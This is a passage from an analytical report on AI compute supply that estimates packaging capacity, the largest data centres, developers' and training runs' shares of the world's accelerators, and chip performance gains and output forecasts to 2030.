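Intel offers the largest alternative to CoWoS. Its EMIB process embeds small silicon bridges in the package's base, so it doesn't need a large interposer cut from a wafer. Taiwanese analysts estimate that EMIB-T, the newer version, will offer the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid. The 2028 figure would be about a fifth of TSMC's capacity. Wei welcomed EMIB-T in July because customers who package their chips at Intel can still buy more wafers from TSMC. In October he was more competitive, calling CoWoS the customers' first choice and saying he had no intention of leaving business to others.

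By the end of 2027, the Taiwanese packaging company ASE could have enough CoWoS-like capacity for 45,000 wafers a month, and the American company Amkor enough for 20,000. But UDN reports that DIGITIMES expects the growth in their orders to come mainly from server processors, such as Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice. Packaging those processors elsewhere still leaves more of TSMC's capacity for accelerators. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 86% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027.

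GlobalFoundries' contract for interposers is worth $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. At $12,000 a wafer, the price of complete CoWoS-S packaging, that would buy 33,000 wafers a year. Interposers alone should cost much less, so the contract probably covers several times as many. TSMC or another packager still has to assemble the packages.

Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips. Samsung has won some business from Nvidia and orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which Tesla also plans to make at TSMC. Wei says a customer needs about five years to adopt another manufacturer's process, test designs on it and reach high volume. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but his estimate is in line with TSMC's own development times. On that estimate, a designer that first turned to Samsung or Intel in 2026 would get few chips from them before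 2031, though designers that started earlier could get them sooner.

Elon Musk is building a fab in Texas, called Terafab, to supply SpaceX and Tesla. ASML's finance chief said ASML's expansion takes Terafab's needs into account, according to Euronext. By October, TSMC was in talks with the project. At TSMC's pace, a fab begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, and a newcomer would probably take longer. Terafab also has to get its EUV machines from ASML, so until ASML can meet all its orders, some of Terafab's machines will be ones that TSMC or a memory maker would otherwise have bought.

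## By late 2026: The share that sites, developers and runs have taken

Any one training run uses only a small part of the world's AI accelerators. In mid-2026 the largest data centre held 4% to 5% of the world's operating accelerators. OpenAI used about 11% at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer. The largest runs with usable estimates seem to have occupied 2% to 4% of the accelerators at a time, and each probably used less than 1% of the computing the world could do in a year.

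### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites, which Epoch estimates hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. The table compares the largest site at three dates with the clusters that trained two earlier models. The operating stock is the accelerators that designers had sold by one quarter earlier.

| Cluster or site | Date | H100e | Share of that year's output | Share of operating stock |
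|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster | 2022 | about 6,400 | about 2% | unknown |
| Llama 3.1's cluster | spring 2024 | 16,384 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 2% | 3% |
| New Carlisle | December 2025 | 470,000 | 4% | 3% |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1,112,000 | about 4% | 4–5% |

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4's cluster, so the 6,400 H100e is an estimate. It is equivalent to about 20,000 A100s, which is how many it would take to perform 2e25 FLOP in three months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The 2% is somewhat too high because Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2022 cover almost only Nvidia. Those estimates also start that year, so they can't be used to calculate a share of the stock. They total about 5 million H100e for 2024. For 2026 the table assumes 30 million, 2.5 times the 12 million of 2025.

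Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site reached 1.1 million H100e on 15 June 2026, slightly before the start of July, when Epoch had projected it would. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing lists three groups of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2, of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000. The filing gives the last group as a plan, so Epoch checked it against satellite images. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of computing hardware and the power supply about 900, roughly what 440,000 such GPUs need. A third building was still under construction in June, and Epoch expects the site to reach 1.8 million H100e in early 2027.

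By electric power, Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts in November and Colossus 2 at 946. But a megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100e, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. If New Carlisle still has only Trainium2, it has about 780,000 H100e. (These are estimates. About 80% of the time, Epoch expects its power figure for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.)

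The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the computing power that designers sell each quarter has doubled every nine. In yearly terms, that is 3.3-fold growth for the largest site and 2.5-fold for output. The largest site's share of output therefore grows by

2^(12/7) / 2^(12/9) = 1.3,

or 30% a year. At that rate it takes more than two and a half years to double. The difference between seven months and nine sounds small, and over two years its effect is small too.

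Known plans give no reason to expect one site's share to keep rising. The largest future site on Epoch AI's list in June 2026 was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e expected at the start of 2028. Growth from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months means a doubling every 10 or 11 months, which is slower than output has grown. The list leaves out sites where construction has not begun, and a fast builder could still open one by early 2028.

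China's largest sites are much smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. That 7% is about 78,000 H100e, close to what the world's largest site had in August 2024.

### Why a site is not a run

Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts buildings as one site if they stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and have the same hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Several developers can share a site, as Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI do at Colossus 2.

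A developer with a large cluster to itself may still train on only part of it. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 for its frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

A run can also be larger than any one site. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. The largest site is a good measure of how far developers have concentrated their chips, but the largest run may be smaller or larger than that site.

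### Five developers at the end of 2025

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five American developers used in December 2025, including for running finished models. The last column of the table divides the central estimates by an operating stock of 16 million H100e.

| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
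| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's stock, to develop and run their models. If chips take two quarters to go into operation instead of one, the stock falls to 12 million. The companies' total also falls, to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the stock, because Epoch derives the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta from chips their parent companies have bought.

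A year earlier, the five used about 1.5 million H100e out of roughly 5 million, or 29%. The 2024 figures are less certain, especially Google DeepMind's, which has an interval of 214,000 to 775,000. But the increase from 29% to 38% is probably real, because all the central estimates except SpaceXAI's grew faster than the world's stock.

### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few accelerators and rent nearly all they use. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ranking developers by ownership would put Google far ahead and leave OpenAI out almost entirely.

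Google is the clearest case of a large owner whose AI laboratory gets only part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 69%, or 3.42 million, were running. Google says that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, since business customers use Gemini through the cloud, and for 57% of the internal half. That gives

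3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 1.57 million H100e.

Epoch acknowledges that the two percentages are guesses, and they are the main reason the interval is so wide. The estimate for Meta also depends on a guess. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, but it uses some of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see, so Epoch assigns roughly half to the AI laboratory, with a range of 33% to 80%.

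OpenAI's figure is better supported, because OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the number of chips from this capacity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the supporting equipment, and a Blackwell GPU needs about 2,090. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough Blackwells to provide 1,210 H100e. Epoch assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the same mix as Nvidia sold them, which gives about 890 H100e per megawatt and 1.74 million in total.

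Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices gives a second estimate, 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the one based on power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch uses the power figure, which requires fewer assumptions. Neither method seems to include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those might add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's total, which would raise its share from 11% to about 14%.

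The main source for Anthropic's capacity is OpenAI's memo to its investors, which gives a figure of 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate is weak evidence, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% as large as OpenAI's. If its computing power was also 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic had about 730,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch's interval. But Anthropic probably had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at two Amazon campuses alone, and it rented Nvidia GPUs and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of around 1 million or more seems right. Trainium2 is cheap for its computing power, which may explain part of the low bill.

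SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, because nearly all its chips were in the two Colossus data centres. (The documentation gives a slightly higher central figure than the table, 635,000.)

Who uses chips can change much faster than who owns them, because a developer that needs chips at once can evidently rent them from a competitor if it pays well above the usual price. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. From October it was also to rent 110,000 GPUs, again about 280,000 H100e, to Google for $920 million a month. Google's rate is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, around three times the $1.30 to $1.60 that customers paid under long contracts signed in 2025.

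### Why OpenAI and Anthropic may take more

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's almost sixfold, while the world's operating stock roughly tripled. Epoch AI expects both companies to keep outgrowing the rest of the industry for a few years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and each dollar buys more computing power than a year earlier. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Both would pay for this from revenue and investment that have grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

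Epoch illustrates the effect with two developers that together start with 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their computing power each year while the stock triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years.

The example assumed that the world's stock would triple. According to Epoch AI, capacity actually grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, which makes the two developers' share rise faster if they still quadruple. OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. A year of such growth would bring them to

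18% × 4 / 2.6 = 28%.

At the same rates they would pass 80% during 2029. Soon after that, their growth would have to slow to the industry's own rate.

They may slow down well before then. Other companies are already using their accelerators. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising and credits its recommendation systems with much of its recent growth, so it has good reason to keep its chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are competing for the same supply, as are the companies that run freely available models such as DeepSeek's. Quadrupling also requires suppliers to deliver. GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases were the most likely cause.

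The direction of change in 2026 seems fairly certain, because the two companies have already signed many of the contracts, but the size of the change is much less certain. A developer's share can also rise without an increase in the share that one run uses.

### How developers divide their chips

A developer uses accelerators for serving customers, for experiments of all kinds and for the final runs that produce its released models.

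In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving its models, so each had roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of the year. Final training runs use a small part of R&D compute. Even MiniMax, which had the highest share that Denain and Wu found, spent under a quarter of its R&D compute on final runs.

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on an estimate that about 40% of its training compute went to a video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate that model's compute precisely. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a little too low because some of the remaining research spending was also for Hailuo. Z.ai's share is also about 12%, which doesn't fit the idea that companies following the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

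For OpenAI in 2025, the three shares multiply as follows. Its stock averaged about 900,000 H100e over the year and the world's about 9.5 million, so OpenAI had 9.5%. Half went to research and development. If a tenth of that went to final runs,

9.5% × 50% × 10% = 0.5%

of the world's computing for the year went into all of OpenAI's final runs together. With MiniMax's 22.6% instead of a tenth, the result would be 1.1%.

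The true figure for 2025 was probably lower than 0.5%, because the 10% is from 2024. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Yet the final run for GPT-5, its main model of 2025, was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI spent the same amount on final runs in both years, their share of this spending fell from 10% to about 5%, and their share of the world's computing was about 0.25%. OpenAI had found that extra training after the main run, such as on problems with checkable answers, improved its models a great deal. Epoch thinks OpenAI released GPT-5 before working out how to do this at full scale because competitors were close behind, and expects the next flagship model to use more compute than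 GPT-4.5.

Like the 2024 figures, these percentages come from spending, so the share of operations would be somewhat higher.

### A check from one large run

The size of a single run provides an independent check. Epoch AI puts the training compute of SpaceXAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, among the largest published estimates for any model. The world's average operating stock of 9.5 million H100e in 2025, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, could perform

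9.5 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15e7 seconds = 2.4e29 FLOP

in the year. Grok 4 is 0.2% of that. At 16-bit precision the stock could do half as much, and Grok 4's share would be 0.4%.

The run's share depends as much on the year chosen as on the precision. SpaceXAI must have finished training Grok 4 by July 2025, and the average operating stock over the twelve months to June 2025 was only about 5 million H100e. Measured against that stock, the run's share is 0.4% at 8-bit precision and 0.8% at 16-bit.

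The share of chip time could be higher still if Grok 4's chips had lower utilisation than the 40% that the calculation assumes for them and for the rest of the world's chips. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% for the ordinary training of the Chinese models, and much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones. A run at 20% would occupy its chips for twice as long as the same run at 40%. Even so, all these shares are well below 2%, and most are close to the result of the multiplication for OpenAI.

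Grok 4's concurrent share is harder to estimate. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e from February 2025, about 3% of the operating stock at the time. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the whole site would have needed 72 days to perform 5e26 FLOP. If SpaceXAI used fewer chips for longer, the concurrent share was below 3%.

### The gap from the 2024 estimate

Epoch's 2024 projection implied that a single run could use 8% to 32% of the world's chips, a range with a geometric mean of 16%. That is the share in use at one time, so it isn't directly comparable with a yearly share of 0.5%, which is about one-thirtieth as large.

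GPT-4.5 is the best case for separating the two, because estimates exist for both the size of its cluster and the length of its run. The middle values of Epoch AI's ranges are about 63,000 H100s and 122 days. OpenAI trained the model between about May and September 2024, when the world's operating stock averaged 2.7 million H100e. The run's concurrent share was therefore about 2.3%, with a range of 1.5% to 3.7%. The stock also averaged about 2.7 million over the whole of 2024, so the yearly compute share was

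2.3% × 122 / 365 = 0.8%,

with a range of 0.4% to 1.7%. By comparison, OpenAI had about 8% of the world's stock on average in 2024, and its final runs took about 7% of its computing budget, which gives 0.6%.

From 16% to 0.8% is a factor of 20, which has three parts of similar size.

| What differs | 2024 assumption | GPT-4.5 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the world's chips | 20% | 7.8% | 2.6 |
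| Share of those chips in the run | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Part of the year the run lasts | not counted | 33% | 3.0 |

The difference between chips held at once and computing used over a year explains only the last row, a factor of three. The other two rows, a factor of seven, reflect real differences between Epoch's assumptions and what OpenAI did. OpenAI had a smaller share of the world's chips than the 2024 projection assumed for a leading laboratory, and it used a smaller part of them for its largest run.

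The 2024 figure was for what a developer could do in 2030, not what developers were already doing, and OpenAI has since come closer to the projection. If OpenAI had put 80% of the chips it had at the end of 2025 on one run, the run would have used 8.7% of the operating stock, just inside the 8–32% range. But OpenAI would have had to stop much of its service to customers and nearly all its experiments during the run.

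The largest runs have not obviously taken a growing share of the world's computing, although training compute has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth of four to five times a year for notable models since 2010. If that growth had continued after GPT-4.5, the largest run's share would have risen, but Grok 4's share was about the same as GPT-4.5's or lower. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that, if the trend continued, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. If the world's operating stock reaches about 100 million H100e by then, as it would with 2.5-fold yearly growth, that run would have a concurrent share of 2.5%, almost the same as GPT-4.5's.

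## 2026–2030: Planned gains in compute per chip

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which reached customers in August 2026, counts as about 8.8 H100e at 8-bit precision. Blackwell counts as about 2.5. On the 8-bit figure, Rubin looks four years ahead of Epoch AI's 2024 projection, which had chips reaching about 9 H100e only in 2030. At 16-bit precision, however, Rubin is worth four H100s, and half of that comes from having two computing dies instead of one.

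### The announced chips

The speeds in the table are "dense" speeds in petaFLOP/s (1e15 operations a second). They leave out the extra operations chipmakers claim for skipping multiplications by zero. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* compares 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin at 4-bit with 10 for the B200, a fivefold gain. Nvidia labels the 50 as a sparse figure and gives 35 for training, so the like-for-like gain is 3.5-fold.

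| Chip | Date | Process | Computing dies | Memory (GB) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 1 | 80 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 5 nm class | 2 | 192 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 nm class | 2 | 288 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | August 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | 288 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.8 |
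| Rubin Ultra, original plan | 2027 | 3 nm | 4 | about 1,000 | 8 | 35 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Rubin Ultra, as later reported | 2027 | 3 nm | 2 | 192 or 256 in tests | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.8 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | undisclosed | stacked | undisclosed | | | | |
| Google TPUv7 | 2025 | 3 nm | 2 | 192 | 2.3 | 4.6 | none | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | early 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | 144 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | late 2027 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 288 | | up to 25 | | up to 13 |
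| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 3 nm | 8 small | 288 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| AMD MI455X | planned for late 2026 | 2 nm | several | 432 | | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The Rubin Ultra speeds are Rubin's speeds scaled by the number of dies. The Trainium4 speeds assume that Amazon's promised tenfold gain over Trainium3 applies at 8-bit precision. If the gain applies only at 4-bit, the Trainium4 speeds would be about half as high.

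Rubin Ultra shows that chip roadmaps can be unreliable even a year ahead. Nvidia originally planned four dies and a terabyte of memory (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*). Huang presented the four-die version again in March 2026, with 800-square-millimetre dies, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. By the start of April, TrendForce (2026) was relaying Taiwanese reports that production planning still assumed two dies. SemiAnalysis then reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die package because it would be too hard to manufacture (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

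Nvidia had not commented on the number of dies by August, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described prototypes with less memory than the ordinary Rubin. Nvidia may not have given up on four dies. In November it announced a version of Rubin for scientific computing, due in 2028, with more than 50,000 of its basic computing cores. Rubin has 28,672, so the new version would need more than two dies (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026)).

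The cancellation would affect the world's supply of computing power much less than it would affect the speed of each package. A package with half the dies has half the speed, but TSMC can make twice as many from the same logic wafers.

Feynman will be Nvidia's first GPU with stacked computing dies, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). Nvidia hasn't published Feynman's speed, so any H100e figure for 2028 or later is an extrapolation.

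### Where the gains came from

A chip can get faster by containing more silicon, by doing more arithmetic per square millimetre, or by storing each number in fewer bits. Only the last two increase the total computing power from a fixed number of wafers, because more silicon per chip means fewer chips per wafer.

The table splits Nvidia's gains into factors that multiply together. It treats all dies as the same size, which is nearly true because Nvidia makes them about as large as one lithography exposure allows.

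| Source of gain | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More silicon | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| More 16-bit FLOP/s per area | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Further gain at 8-bit | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Total at 8-bit** | **2.5** | **3.5** | **8.8** |
| Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit | 2.0 | no change | 2.0 |

Most of Blackwell's advantage over the H100 came from its second die. Rubin has no more silicon than Blackwell, so its whole 3.5-fold gain is in compute per unit of silicon. A factor of about 1.6 probably came from the move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, because Rubin has 62% more transistors than the B300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. The rest came from design. Rubin's tensor cores, the units that multiply tables of numbers, process twice as much data per clock cycle, according to Jon Peddie Research. Since 16-bit speed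 rose only 1.6-fold, Nvidia seems to have reserved most of that improvement for lower precisions.

Nvidia had earlier raised the B300's 4-bit speed by 50% on the same manufacturing process by replacing many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, with 4-bit ones (SemiAnalysis). Designers can repeat this only while chips still have high-precision circuits to remove.

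Rubin's gain in H100e per wafer is less certain. A wafer with 28 good dies of this size provides 28 H100e if the dies are used for H100s, 35 if they are used for B200s and about 123 if they are used for Rubins. But SemiAnalysis's estimate of 6.4 Rubins per 3-nanometre wafer implies only 56 H100e, probably in part because it covers supporting chips that Nvidia did not have to make from the same wafers when it made the H100. The gain over Blackwell is therefore between 1.6-fold and 3.5-fold. Even at 56 H100e per wafer, Rubin provides more than the TPUv7, which provides about 32.

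Each gigabyte of the scarce memory also supports 3.5 times as much computing power in Rubin as in the B300, because Rubin has 33 gigabytes per H100e, compared with the B300's 115. If a gigabyte of HBM4 takes a third more DRAM wafer area than a gigabyte of HBM3E, each memory wafer still supports about 2.6 times as much. Nvidia's reported switch to eight-layer stacks, which would spread the supply over more chips, extends to Rubin Ultra, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026).

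Utilisation may be lower on Rubin, whose memory can deliver 1.1 bytes for every thousand 8-bit operations, compared with 1.7 for the H100. Power limits can also keep a chip below its peak speed. A training run on Rubin may therefore not get the full 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell, although Nvidia projects that a very large model would need only a quarter as many Rubins as Blackwells.

### Packages as large as a small plate

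TSMC's packaging plans mostly involve putting more silicon in each package. In April 2026, TSMC was making 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large computing dies and 20 memory stacks (TSMC 2026). Larger versions, with up to 24 memory stacks, should follow in 2029.

A 14-reticle interposer covers about 12,000 square millimetres, or 110 millimetres on a side if it is square. A wafer holds only two in a straight grid, although it has almost six times the interposer's area. A two-by-two block would not fit because its corners would be 155 millimetres from the wafer's centre, outside the usable radius of 147 millimetres. TSMC could fit a third interposer by centring it above the other two.

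One packaging wafer carries 30 computing dies if it fits three ten-die packages and 20 if it fits two, compared with 29 with H100s. Larger packages therefore don't increase the number of computing dies a CoWoS line can package unless TSMC also stacks the dies. They do shorten the distance data travels between dies, which helps utilisation.

Larger packages also put more parts at risk. If each of 30 dies and stacks has a 99% chance of working after assembly and the joining succeeds 95% of the time, as in the earlier Blackwell example, only 70% of the packages work. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC already achieves yields above 98% at 5.5 reticles. That figure probably covers only the packaging step, and it is weak evidence of the yield for a package two and a half times as large.

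TSMC claims that a package in 2029 could have 48 times as many computing transistors as one from 2024. It calculates this by comparing 24 stacked dies with two, a factor of 12, and multiplying by four for the higher transistor density of its A14 process relative to its old 7-nanometre one. The extra dies need 12 times the wafer area, so only the higher density would raise computing power per wafer. Leading accelerators in 2024 already had part of that density gain because they were on 5-nanometre-class processes. Many designs also use the lower die of a stacked pair for memory rather than computing, since a computing die underneath can overheat. Using the lower dies this way would reduce the increase in computing transistors per package from 48-fold to 24-fold.

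### Does 4-bit arithmetic count for training?

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Gradients in training range from very large to very small, and if the small ones all round to zero, the model stops learning from them. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values cover that block's range.

The best evidence that 4-bit training works comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. In 2025 its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly in 4-bit. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and a version trained in 8-bit scored 62.62%. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was also training the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family in 4-bit.

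At six operations per parameter per token, the 12-billion-parameter run used about 7e23 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Small errors could matter more in larger models or longer runs. The researchers kept about 16% of the matrix-multiplication layers in 16-bit precision because the model was sensitive to errors there.

On Rubin that exception is expensive, because 16-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times slower than 8-bit. Take the time for an all-8-bit run as 1. If a fraction f of the operations stays in 16-bit and the rest moves to 4-bit, the run takes

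(1 − f)/2 + 4.4 × f.

At f = 0.16, the run takes 1.12 times as long as it would in 8-bit. The two take the same time when f is about 0.13. If the sensitive layers can run in 8-bit instead, the relative time falls to 0.58, which makes the run 1.7 times as fast as in 8-bit. Whether 4-bit adds to the supply of training compute on Rubin therefore depends heavily on the precision developers use for a small part of the model.

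4-bit precision is easier to use when a finished model is only generating text. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, so developers could gain something from 4-bit even if they do all the learning itself in 8-bit. It seems best to keep counting H100e at 8-bit and treat 4-bit as a possible extra gain of up to 1.7-fold.

### From performance per dollar to performance per wafer

Epoch AI finds that the performance customers get per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all the growth came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Blackwell.

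This growth rate already includes some gains in 4-bit speed. Epoch measures performance by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, which rates the B300 at 1.5 times the B200, although their 8-bit speeds are the same. Using the B300's 8-bit speed in Epoch's quarterly figures lowers the growth rate to about 40% a year.

Even 40% does not measure growth in performance per wafer, because chip prices include the designer's profit. A buyer who switches from GPUs to TPUs gets more performance per dollar, although each TSMC wafer provides no more computing performance than before.

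The chips are a better guide. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed per die rose 4.4-fold, or 45% a year, and 16-bit speed per die doubled, a rise of 19% a year. SemiAnalysis's figure of 6.4 Rubins per wafer implies that compute per wafer also doubled, from 28 to 56 H100 equivalents.

New manufacturing processes alone will provide much less. Tom's Hardware puts the gain in transistor density at 15% to 20% every three years, or 5% to 6% a year. TSMC's A13, due in 2029, reduces chip area by only 6% compared with A14 and will come too late for most of the chips in a mid-2030 run.

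The cases below start from Rubin at 56 H100e per wafer. In the low case, designers add only a little to the gains from new manufacturing processes. The middle case continues the 16-bit trend, and the high case repeats the 8-bit gains made between the H100 and Rubin.

| Case | Growth per year | Gain from 2026 to 2030 | H100e per wafer in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1.5-fold | 82 |
| Middle | 20% | 2.1-fold | 116 |
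| High | 45% | 4.4-fold | 248 |

The high case is hard to believe unless chipmakers again shift a large amount of silicon to low-precision arithmetic, and 4-bit formats leave little room to do so. An outcome close to the middle case seems most likely.

That would be enough to meet the 2024 projection, which assumed that a die of fixed size would be worth about 9 H100e in 2030. A Rubin die is worth 4.4 at 8-bit, so reaching 9 would take growth of about 20% a year. At 16-bit, a Rubin die is worth only two H100 dies, and reaching nine would take 46% a year. Chips are therefore on course to meet the projection if developers train the largest models of 2030 in 8-bit or less, but well behind it if they need 16-bit.

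## 2025–2026: New forecasts of output in 2030

Forecasters estimate future accelerator output in two ways. A bottom-up forecast starts from the factories. For each input,

H100e per year = wafers per year × good chips per wafer × H100e per chip,

and the input with the lowest result sets the forecast. A top-down forecast starts from money:

H100e per year = spending × share that buys accelerators / price per H100e.

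Bottom-up forecasts are the better guide for the next two or three years, because suppliers have already built or started building nearly every plant that can affect output in that time. Top-down forecasts reach further ahead, but they assume that suppliers will make whatever customers can pay for.

### How the 2024 projection has done

Epoch AI's bottom-up 2024 projection has so far been too low. The middle column below uses its central annual growth rates, 60% for the number of dies and 44% for computing power per chip. The figures for 2026 are partly estimates.

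| Quantity | 2024 projection | Data to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers per month, end of 2026 | 59,000 | 130,000–140,000 |
| Growth in HBM supply | 45–60% a year | about 100% a year |
| Accelerators' share of leading-edge wafers, 2025 | 5% | 12% |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 9 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 20 million H100e | about 50 million H100e |

Even if die production had doubled every year, the fastest growth in Epoch's range, the stock would have reached only 27 million by the end of 2026.

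Most of the error comes from the starting point. The calculation begins with 2 million H100s made in 2024, but designers sold about 5.3 million H100e that year, by Epoch AI's later count. At the central growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, 5.3 million becomes 28 million in 2026, close to the roughly 30 million that designers probably sold.

The predicted growth rate was about right because two errors roughly offset each other. TSMC's CoWoS output almost doubled each year instead of growing by the predicted 60%, while the computing power from each packaging wafer rose more slowly than predicted, by about 23% a year.

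The HBM row is the least certain. HBM revenue doubled in 2025, and TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* forecasts that demand will more than double in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of the HBM in accelerators has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, but newer stacks are faster, so total capacity in gigabytes must have grown more slowly.

Logic wafers, which Epoch expected to make no significant difference before 2030, were already scarce at 3 nanometres in 2026.

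### Forecasts from the factories

DIGITIMES put shipments of "high-end" accelerators above 10 million in 2025 and expects 26 million in 2027, according to UDN. It expects TSMC to package 22.3 million of the 2027 total, and TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year. That is about ten accelerators per wafer, or slightly more, since some of the wafers are for server processors.

An earlier forecast from the same firm shows how far off such numbers can be. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected accelerator shipments to grow almost 30% in 2026 and thought a packaging shortage fairly unlikely. Its capacity figure implied about 78,000 CoWoS wafers a month for 2026, but TSMC probably averaged about 100,000, and packaging was still in short supply.

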